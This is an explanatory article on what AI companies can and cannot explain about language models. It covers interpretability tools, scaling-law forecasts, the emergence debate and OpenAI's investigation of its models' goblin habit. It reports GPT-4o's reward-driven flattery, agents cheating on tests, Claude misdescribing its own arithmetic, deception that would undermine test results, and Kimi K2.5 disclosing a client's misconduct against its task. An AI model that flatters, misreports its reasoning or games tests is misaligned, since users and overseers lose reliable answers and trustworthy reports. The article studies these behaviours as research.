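# What AI companies can and cannot explain about their own language models

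## What it means to say that nobody understands a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on these models. They write essays and computer code by repeating this calculation, adding a word or fragment to the text each time.

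The companies that build language models say they do not understand them. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for businesses, begins by saying that "nobody understands how large language models work". It also reports that the company's researchers found many millions of concepts represented inside Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's own models. Research that explains a model's behaviour from what happens inside it is called interpretability, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that every leading AI company now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. The companies' ignorance is therefore partial, and they already know a great deal about their models.

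### What the makers know

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the full specification of two models that are far from the newest but that anyone can download. The larger one contains 116.8 billion weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output.

An algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the usual procedure. Researchers start with random values, give the model a snippet of text, and have it predict the next word. A separate algorithm then nudges the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Each nudge replaces the list of weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L measures how wrong the predictions are, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. For the larger gpt-oss model,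 this took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI then trained the model further on problems in coding, mathematics and science, so that it writes out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it answers.

This procedure is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course on machine learning often have to program its core themselves.

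The finished model is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out its parts in a form that interpretability researchers still use. Suppose the text so far is "The president was Barack", and suppose for simplicity that each word counts as one unit, or token. The larger gpt-oss model would handle it like this:

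1. The program looks up each token in a table covering a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The table supplies a list of 2,880 numbers for each one. This list is the starting state of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each word position that every layer of the model reads and adds to.
2. The text then passes through 36 layers, and each layer begins with attention. An attention head computes how much each earlier position matters to the current one, takes a weighted mixture of information from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. This is how something from "president" can reach the position of "Barack". Each layer has 64 such heads.
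3. The second half of the layer works on each position separately, and it consists of neurons. A neuron, in the simplest version, multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own weights, sums them, and passes the total through a simple curve to output a single number. Further weights convert the neurons' outputs into another list of 2,880 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream.
4. After the last layer, a second table converts the stream at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the total. The program picks a token, perhaps "Obama", appends it, and starts again.

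The final residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's original list and 72 contributions, two from each of the 36 layers. Every number the model computes in this process is an activation. After training, the weights stay the same for every prompt, while activations depend on the input.

For a very small transformer, this description already comes close to an explanation. Elhage and colleagues considered one with no layers, only the two tables. It can at best reproduce how often one token follows another, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". They then worked out much of what happens in models with one or two layers that contain attention but no neurons. They had far more trouble with neurons, and called this a major weakness of their work. This matters because the parts of the layers that contain the neurons hold 98% of the weights in the larger gpt-oss model.

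### What remains unexplained

Anyone who has a model's weights and a prompt can recompute the model's output exactly, number by number. But they generally cannot explain why those numbers produce that answer, or predict what the model will do with a different prompt without running it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the gap using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of understanding an information-processing machine. The implementation level covers the physical or numerical operations, the algorithmic level covers the procedure those operations carry out, and the computational level covers what the procedure is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers know essentially everything about a neural network at the implementation level, but that it is not obvious how to get from there to the other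 two. A physicist who could measure and move every atom in a storm but had no meteorology would be in a similar position.

Understanding of the training process is also incomplete. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish ignorance of what a trained network has encoded from ignorance of how its weights reached their values. Full access to the training process does not remove the second kind of ignorance, because small differences in the starting weights or data can grow into large ones, and each update depends on the results of earlier ones. These properties are basic to how networks learn, and Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

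People often use the phrase "black box" for all of this. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. Its main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, is not too complicated to follow, so the obstacle is lack of access.

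The gpt-oss models are the reverse case, openly available but poorly understood. Claude is a black box in both senses to a customer, who has neither access to its weights nor an understanding of how it works. The Anthropic engineers who hold the weights lack only the understanding. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person. Even for someone with access, the raw weights may be the wrong thing to examine.

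People still confuse the two meanings. At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked his audience who fully understands modern AI. The answer on his slide was that AIs are black boxes that no one fully understands. One listener, a self-described armchair researcher, objected afterwards that this combined two separate claims. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026) agrees that nobody fully understands the models but rejects the claim that nobody can look inside them. That seems right. The companies are admitting that they don't fully understand their models, even though they can see everything inside them.

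### Amodei's statement and the young-science reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known version of the admission in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He was speaking for the industry as well as his own company.

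Amodei contrasted language models with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Developers set the conditions for training, during which the model's internal machinery takes shape. Amodei concluded that developers who do not understand this machinery cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. He wanted interpretability to catch up before much more powerful systems arrive, and gave Anthropic a target date of 2027.

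For many uses, it is reasonable to rely on a system that works without understanding how it works. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* discusses a similar view, that scientists can establish that a method is reliable without knowing its inner workings. But Amodei worries about deception, which would cast doubt on a model's good behaviour in tests as evidence. He compares relying on such tests to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

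Another reply is that nobody understands these models, but that this is not strange. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that technology has often come before the theory that explains it. Steam engines helped prompt thermodynamics, and aircraft built largely by trial and error helped prompt aerodynamics. Neural networks are in some ways easier to study than engines were, because researchers can write down the exact equations of training and record every weight and activation. They write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden" and attribute the difficulty to complexity. Henry makes a similar point about the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what the wiring does.

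This weakens Amodei's word "unprecedented", as does his own footnote, which lists economies, snowflakes and brain development among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. But the ignorance is still real. Simon and colleagues call current understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice. The theory they expect would mostly describe broad averages, such as how performance changes with size, and would not explain why a model gave a particular answer. The steam engine is also an imperfect precedent. Its builders lacked the laws of heat, but they had designed every valve and could say what it was for, whereas the makers of a language model cannot say what a neuron is for.

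So the two sides mostly disagree about how alarmed to be. Neither claims that anyone already understands language models, and judging how much progress has been made requires a standard for what counts as an explanation.

### Four tests of an explanation

Rudin gives the example of an analyst who builds a simple model to explain a more complex tool, which predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Since age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, the simple model might closely match the tool's predictions by using race. Its explanation, "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", would fit the predictions but be false, because the tool doesn't use race in its calculation.

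Ayonrinde and Jaburi have terms for this difference. They call an account behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. They reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that meet four conditions. The explanation must concern the network itself and not the software around it, which rules out just reading a model's written reasoning. It must refer to things that actually exist in the network. It must trace a causal chain from input to output without unexplained gaps. And it must be falsifiable, meaning it yields predictions that could turn out wrong.

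Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take a similar idea of mechanism from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. They define a mechanism as parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon, and a description that only records regularities does not qualify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each trained network contains one underlying explanation, which researchers try to recover, but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. A biologist, similarly, may study an organ or a cell depending on the question, and neither is the true level. If two research groups report different parts inside the same model, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view implies that at least one group has made a mistake, while Williams and colleagues' view allows that both may be right for their own purposes.

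Both views leave room for the same practical checks, and four of them can be drawn from this literature.

The least demanding test is whether an explanation describes the behaviour it is meant to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this accuracy and define it as the probability that the explanation assigns to the data researchers used to build it. An explanation must pass this test, but passing is weak evidence that it is correct. They cite a case in which two teams studied the same small model on the same task and proposed mechanisms that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

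A harder test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes as the account predicts. Williams and colleagues treat support for this kind of intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, because knowing which parts produce a phenomenon tells one how to alter it. Correlation alone does not provide that knowledge. Ice cream sales rise with both temperature and shark attacks, for example, but preventing shark attacks would not affect sales.

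An account should also predict behaviour on inputs or training runs that researchers did not use to form it, which is called held-out prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the older term "fruitfulness" and compare it to a model's score on a test set excluded from its training data. They also cite the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation should be hard to vary. If researchers can patch an account after every failure by adding another special case, its fit to past data is very weak evidence for it.

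The last test is coverage, or how much of the model the account explains. It adapts what philosophers call scope or unification, the ability of one explanation to account for many separate observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find current methods poor at this because researchers typically explain one task at a time, with few general principles that connect the results. Coverage is also the hardest of the four to measure, since a percentage could refer to the model's parts, inputs or behaviours, and the three percentages may differ.

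An explanation can pass some of these tests without being mechanistic. A training-history explanation identifies the data or reward that produced a behaviour but not how the model computes it, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes this kind of explanation. But if engineers remove the suspect data, retrain the model and find the behaviour gone, the explanation has passed a test of intervention. It may be enough for someone who only wants the behaviour to stop.

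### Tools for looking inside

The obvious place to look for a mechanism is the single neuron, and this sometimes worked in early research on image models. Amodei describes a neuron that detected cars by combining signals from neurons that detected wheels. In language models, his colleagues found that a few neurons could be understood on their own, but the vast majority responded to many unrelated words and ideas.

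Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activations, usually spread over many neurons, that represents something a person can name. Some researchers use the word for the thing itself, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than the pattern. According to the superposition hypothesis, single neurons are hard to interpret because a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap. This is still a hypothesis, and researchers disagree about how interpretable single neurons are.

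A toy case shows the idea. Take three neurons and four invented features, each with its own pattern across the neurons:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| San Francisco | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| fog | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a sentence produces the activations (3, 5, 2). No neuron alone explains much, because the 5, for example, could mean almost anything. But the whole list equals 3 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 1), and no other pair from the table adds up to it, so the list contains "bridge" at strength 3 and "San Francisco" at strength 2.

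Nobody has the table for a real model. To produce one, researchers train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of patterns and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them, with as little error as possible. People or another AI system then inspect the texts that activate each pattern and name it. The method assumes that features add up in this way and that few are present at once. The features are also finer or coarser depending on how long a list the researcher chooses, and Williams and colleagues note that there is no principled basis for preferring one list to another.

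A probe is a more modest tool, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information from activations. In the toy case, a probe that adds half of neuron 1 to half of neuron 2 and subtracts half of neuron 3 gives 1.5 + 2.5 − 1 = 3, the correct strength for "bridge". "San Francisco" and "red" don't affect its result, but it would register some "bridge" whenever "fog" was present, because the two overlap.

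A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. Ablation removes a pattern. Removing the "bridge" part turns (3, 5, 2) into (0, 2, 2), and if the model still talks about bridges exactly as before, the pattern was probably not the cause. Steering adds a pattern. Adding four units of "bridge" to the original activations gives (7, 9, 2), and if the feature does what its name suggests, the model should mention bridges even when nobody asked about them. Anthropic did this with a real feature in 2024, and for 24 hours let the public talk to a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in response to almost any query.

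Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, require all three kinds of evidence before saying that a pattern represents something. A probe must be able to read the information from the pattern, removing the information must hurt the model's performance on the relevant task, and inserting it must predictably cause the model to misrepresent its input.

Even then the results can be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have switched off one part of a model and found that other parts took over its work, so the lack of a visible effect does not prove that the part was doing nothing. Researchers may also have identified only a small share of a model's concepts. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case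 the 30 million would be about 3% of them.

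## Forecasting a model's performance before it is trained

AI companies can forecast part of a model's performance before training it, without identifying any features inside it. They train much smaller models, measure how performance improves with size, and extend the trend to the larger model.

### Scaling laws

AI companies forecast loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, better than any other quantity. Researchers calculate it by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a test text. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

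Within one family of models, the loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training. Researchers call this kind of relationship a scaling law. They usually write it as L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a, b and c are constants they choose to fit the runs they have finished. Because b is negative, aC^b shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing power developers used, since nobody could predict every word of a text.

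In an invented example, a company trains three small models with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing power, and their losses are 3.5, 2.5 and 2.0. The first hundredfold increase in computing power lowered the loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. If the drops keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 0.5, so the loss approaches a floor of 1.5. The three losses are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 above that floor, which gives L(C) = 2C^−0.15 + 1.5.

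The company now plans a model with 100 million units, 10,000 times as much as its largest run so far. That is two more hundredfold increases, so the part of the loss above the floor halves twice, to 0.125, and the forecast is 1.625. Ignoring the floor and assuming that each hundredfold increase cuts the whole loss by a fifth, as the last one did, would give a much lower forecast of 1.28.

Attention heads, neurons and features do not come into the calculation at all.

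### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, by fitting the formula to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Staff made the forecast shortly after the main run began and used none of its partial results. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

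It is hard to judge what a model can do from its loss, so OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises. It based this forecast on small models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The report plots the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

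These were held-out predictions, but the method only works for problems that every small model can solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. It can predict how much better a large model will be at something small models already do occasionally, but not which entirely new skills will appear. OpenAI also kept secret GPT-4's size and the amount of computing used to train it, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

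OpenAI was still working this way in 2025. On the day it released GPT-4.5, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in an interview that OpenAI projects each model's performance from all the earlier ones, and that GPT-4.5 had performed as projected (Kantrowitz, 2025). He was promoting a new product and gave no error figures. A speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of annotated quotations from a discussion among OpenAI staff, was more candid about the gap between loss and ability. The speaker said that the test loss is predictable and that lowering it "magically" brings "greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

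### Forecasting particular skills

Researchers outside OpenAI disagree about how far anyone can forecast specific skills. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend. Small choices also affected the results. On one question-answering test, which training data seemed better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code.

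Five months later, researchers at Apple reported much better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). They predicted test scores directly from computing power, without first predicting the loss. Their formula was −log Q = A/C^α, where C is computing power and Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. They fitted A and α separately for each of 12 tests. Their forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times more computing power than any used in the fit were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error was nearly six points, on mathematical word problems.

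The two findings are compatible. For this forecast, Krajewski and colleagues used only models with the same ratio of training data to model size and excluded any run that scored close to random guessing from the fit. They also extrapolated much less far than OpenAI had. Skills look predictable when a developer keeps everything but scale constant and the skill has already begun to show. Lourie and colleagues asked whether a trend found in one setting carries over to another, and it often didn't.

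According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), scores on multiple-choice tests are particularly hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives each wrong answer, as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. If the three wrong answers get 20% each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets 45%, it fails.

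*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to forecast performance instead of a simple formula. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. Its forecasts do not explain the performance they predict, because nobody has interpreted the forecasting network. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses an easier problem. It estimates the upper range of scores that models with a given computing budget reach after further training, rather than the score of any one model.

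### The dispute over emergent abilities

Skills that small models lack completely would be the hardest to forecast. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but the 13-billion-weight version did far better. On a test of word meaning called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design was the reason. Google's PaLM, with much the same design and about three times as many weights, later did better than chance.

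If abilities do arrive like this, a larger model could acquire a dangerous one without warning. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how researchers keep score. Suppose that a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. Its chance of getting all L digits right is then p^L. For a five-digit answer:

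| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The last column improves in equal steps, while the middle one starts near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. On a test of 20 questions, a model with a 3% chance of getting each one right would score zero more than half the time.

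Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of different sizes. The jump in arithmetic scores disappeared when they counted wrong digits. Even the smallest model scored above chance when they asked more questions. They also found that more than 92% of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They agreed that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, but pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They added that a smoother measure does not by itself show at what scale correct answers will start to appear, which a developer worried about a dangerous skill needs to know.

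Later evidence supports each side in part. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found that performance on puzzles with several steps appeared to jump among 19 models. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted how the stronger ones would do on every step except the last. In one set of puzzles the last step was a simple division, so the jump more likely came from accumulated errors than from a new ability. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams and found that performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level, even when smoother measures replaced accuracy.

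Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) seem to offer the best resolution in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data, then tested them on adding numbers longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't. The share that learned it mostly rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they may by chance see either a sudden jump or a steady climb. The split also appeared with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create it. A good forecast would therefore give the probability that a model of a certain size learns the skill, but companies cannot afford to estimate it by training a very large model hundreds of times.

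In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied copies of small models saved throughout training to see what changes inside a model when it gains a skill. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Its probability of giving the right answer stayed very low and then jumped, just as several attention heads learned to attend to the relevant earlier positions. The researchers then took the copy from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from just after it. This recovered most of the new ability. The intervention gives evidence about the cause of the jump, which no scaling law provides, but the largest model had only 410 million weights and the timing of the jump still varied at random.

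The argument has not ended. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### A proposed theory of deep learning

Scaling laws are patterns researchers found by measurement, and nobody knows why they hold. Simon and colleagues think a mathematical theory will eventually explain them. This theory, which they call learning mechanics, would describe broad averages, and they want to derive it from the equations of training.

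They offer several kinds of evidence that such a theory is on its way. Mathematicians can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. Others become easier to analyse as their width approaches infinity. With adjustments based on this work, engineers can find a good training step size on a small model and use it on a large one. Networks with different designs also often develop similar internal representations, which suggests a common cause.

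Their clearest example is a law that researchers first observed and then largely explained. For a bowl-shaped loss L(θ) = sθ²/2, where s is the curvature, a training step of size η moves the weight from θ to (1 − ηs)θ. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it than it started, so training should become unstable. In experiments with image classifiers, the sharpest curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η, and then stayed there. Theorists later showed that it stays there because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. But the experiments used all the training data at every step, and theorists have yet to extend the full explanation to the methods that companies use for language models.

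Simon and colleagues also say that a successful theory of scaling laws would predict the exponent, b in the formula above, from the data and the network's design before anyone trains the network. No current theory does this reliably.

Proponents of learning mechanics call mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science", because it depends more on human judgement of experiments than on compact mathematical laws. They don't mean this as a dismissal, since meaningful concepts are hard to put into equations. For example, they point out how hard it is to write a formula that tells cats from dogs using pixel values. They expect learning mechanics to be precise but too low-level to show what anything in a network means. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and expect each to need the other.

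### How far the comparison with gases goes

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Boyle's law. In 1662 Robert Boyle reported that halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. Engineers could rely on this long before physicists derived it from the motion of molecules. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because a law about a system's overall behavior can be accurate even when nobody understands the system's parts.

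But Boyle's law is much more general. It holds approximately for air, helium and carbon dioxide, whereas developers have to fit a, b and c again when they change the data or the model's design. They also use the fitted formula far beyond the range they have measured, by a factor of 10,000 for GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues describe emergent abilities as phase transitions. The condensation of steam is one such transition. If steam is compressed at 100°C, its pressure rises much as Boyle's law predicts until it reaches atmospheric pressure, and then the steam turns into water. Boyle's law does not predict this change. To predict it from theory, physicists had to account for the attraction between molecules. If even some emergent abilities are phase transitions of this sort, forecasting them may require knowledge of mechanisms like the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found.

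The comparison is weakest for individual behaviour. An engineer who knows the pressure in a boiler doesn't need to know where each molecule goes, but people who use a language model care about particular answers, and two models with the same loss can answer very differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a pair of models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

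## Why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and later versions did it more. No scaling law could have predicted this habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward that the company used in training, but this does not explain how the models' internal computations produce it.

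### How OpenAI found the cause

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

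A few months later GPT-5.4 produced a bigger increase, and OpenAI looked at which conversations the creatures appeared in. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that if the models had simply picked up an internet fashion, the mentions would have been more evenly spread.

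This didn't prove that training was responsible, because people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games, and the instruction itself encourages whimsy. But mentions also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the stage of training that taught its models to adopt personalities.

That stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word.

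Because Codex compared answers to the same task, a difference in subject matter cannot explain the result. But the answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that. A more direct check would be to replace "goblin" with a duller word in an answer and score it again. OpenAI doesn't report doing this or say how large the difference in scores was.

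The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy instruction, but the model also mentioned goblins in other answers. OpenAI tracked how often it mentioned them during training, with and without the instruction. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. With invented numbers, mentions might rise from 20 to 60 per thousand answers with the instruction, and from 0.2 to 0.6 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers with the instruction to answers without it.

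OpenAI also described how the habit could reinforce itself. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate examples, and this makes goblins more likely still. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

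### Whether the fixes confirm the explanation

Mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. This drop is weaker evidence about the cause of the habit than it may appear. Whatever the cause, mentions of goblins across ChatGPT would fall by about 66% if former Nerdy users simply began to get them at the same rate as everyone else.

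GPT-5.5 provides better evidence. It had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though OpenAI never released it with a Nerdy personality. An instruction that users could no longer select can't have caused that increase, but a habit left by earlier training in the weights or the fine-tuning examples could have. Still, OpenAI explained the increase after observing it rather than predicting it.

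Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction against them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and became public a few days before OpenAI explained it. The instruction left the model's weights unchanged, and anyone who had noticed the goblins could have written it without the investigation.

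The investigation also led OpenAI to remove the reward from training and to filter examples with creature words out of its data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, it will be hard to know which change was responsible, because filtering out creature words would probably reduce mentions of goblins even if the reward had not caused them. OpenAI could separate the two effects by training one small model with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered, but it reports no such experiment.

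### What the explanation leaves out

OpenAI is probably right that the reward for playfulness was the main cause. It favoured creature words, which were most common in the setting where the reward applied and became more frequent there as training went on. But the company doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures over other ways of being playful, how the model stores the habit, or why the habit spread so evenly to answers without the Nerdy instruction.

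The spread might be even because training added the same amount, *d*, to the model's score for "goblin" whatever the prompt was. The model's probabilities depend on *e* raised to the power of its scores, so this would multiply the probability of a rare word by about e^d, however low it was to begin with. Adding 1.1, for example, would roughly triple the probability both with the Nerdy instruction and without it.

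Another possibility is that training strengthened a broader feature, such as "whimsical creature", that the model uses in many settings. The raccoons and pigeons fit this explanation a little better, although the reward may have favoured each of those words separately. If a broader feature is responsible, ablating it should reduce mentions of all the creatures together, while adjusting the score for "goblin" would affect only goblins. OpenAI reports no such experiment, though in other cases researchers have found internal features that help explain how a trait spreads.

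This may not matter much for OpenAI's purposes. The company wanted its models to stop mentioning goblins, and an account of the training was enough to suggest what to remove. But the account covers only one verbal habit and gives little help in predicting which habit the next reward will produce.

### The earlier case of GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI had dealt with a similar problem a year before. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. In the post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI partly blamed rewards for this too. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been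 keeping flattery in check.

This explanation was less specific than the one for the goblins. OpenAI named a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, but did not report how much each had contributed. In the goblin case, it compared answers to the same tasks and singled out one reward. The flattery was easier to fix, however, because OpenAI could return to the previous version of the model without knowing exactly what had gone wrong with the new one.

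People noticed both problems before any standard test detected them. The flattering version did well in OpenAI's routine evaluations, none of which specifically tracked flattery. Some of the company's testers, though, felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI can trace a behaviour back through training only after someone has noticed it.

### Written reasoning as evidence

When an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, cheats on a test or ignores a restriction, investigating why is harder than searching for the word "goblin". The cause might be a misunderstanding, a mistake or an attempt to deceive, and the right response depends on which it was. Investigators often start with the agent's written reasoning, which can be very informative but isn't a record of the underlying computation. Claude, for example, has given a false account of how it does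 arithmetic.

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues did this sort of investigation on openly available models in *Why Did My Model Do That?*. In one experiment, they asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to improve an email seeking investment in a business based in Myanmar. The business's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used its product to monitor and target ethnic minorities. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs, but in none when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

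In its reasoning, the model cited many motives at once, including legal duties, human rights and the interests of investors. The researchers tested these motives by changing the documents and the prompt. Removing the ethical content cut disclosure from 65% to 35%, even though ethics was not the reason the model gave most often. That was about three times the effect of any other single change. Disclosure fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several motives together.

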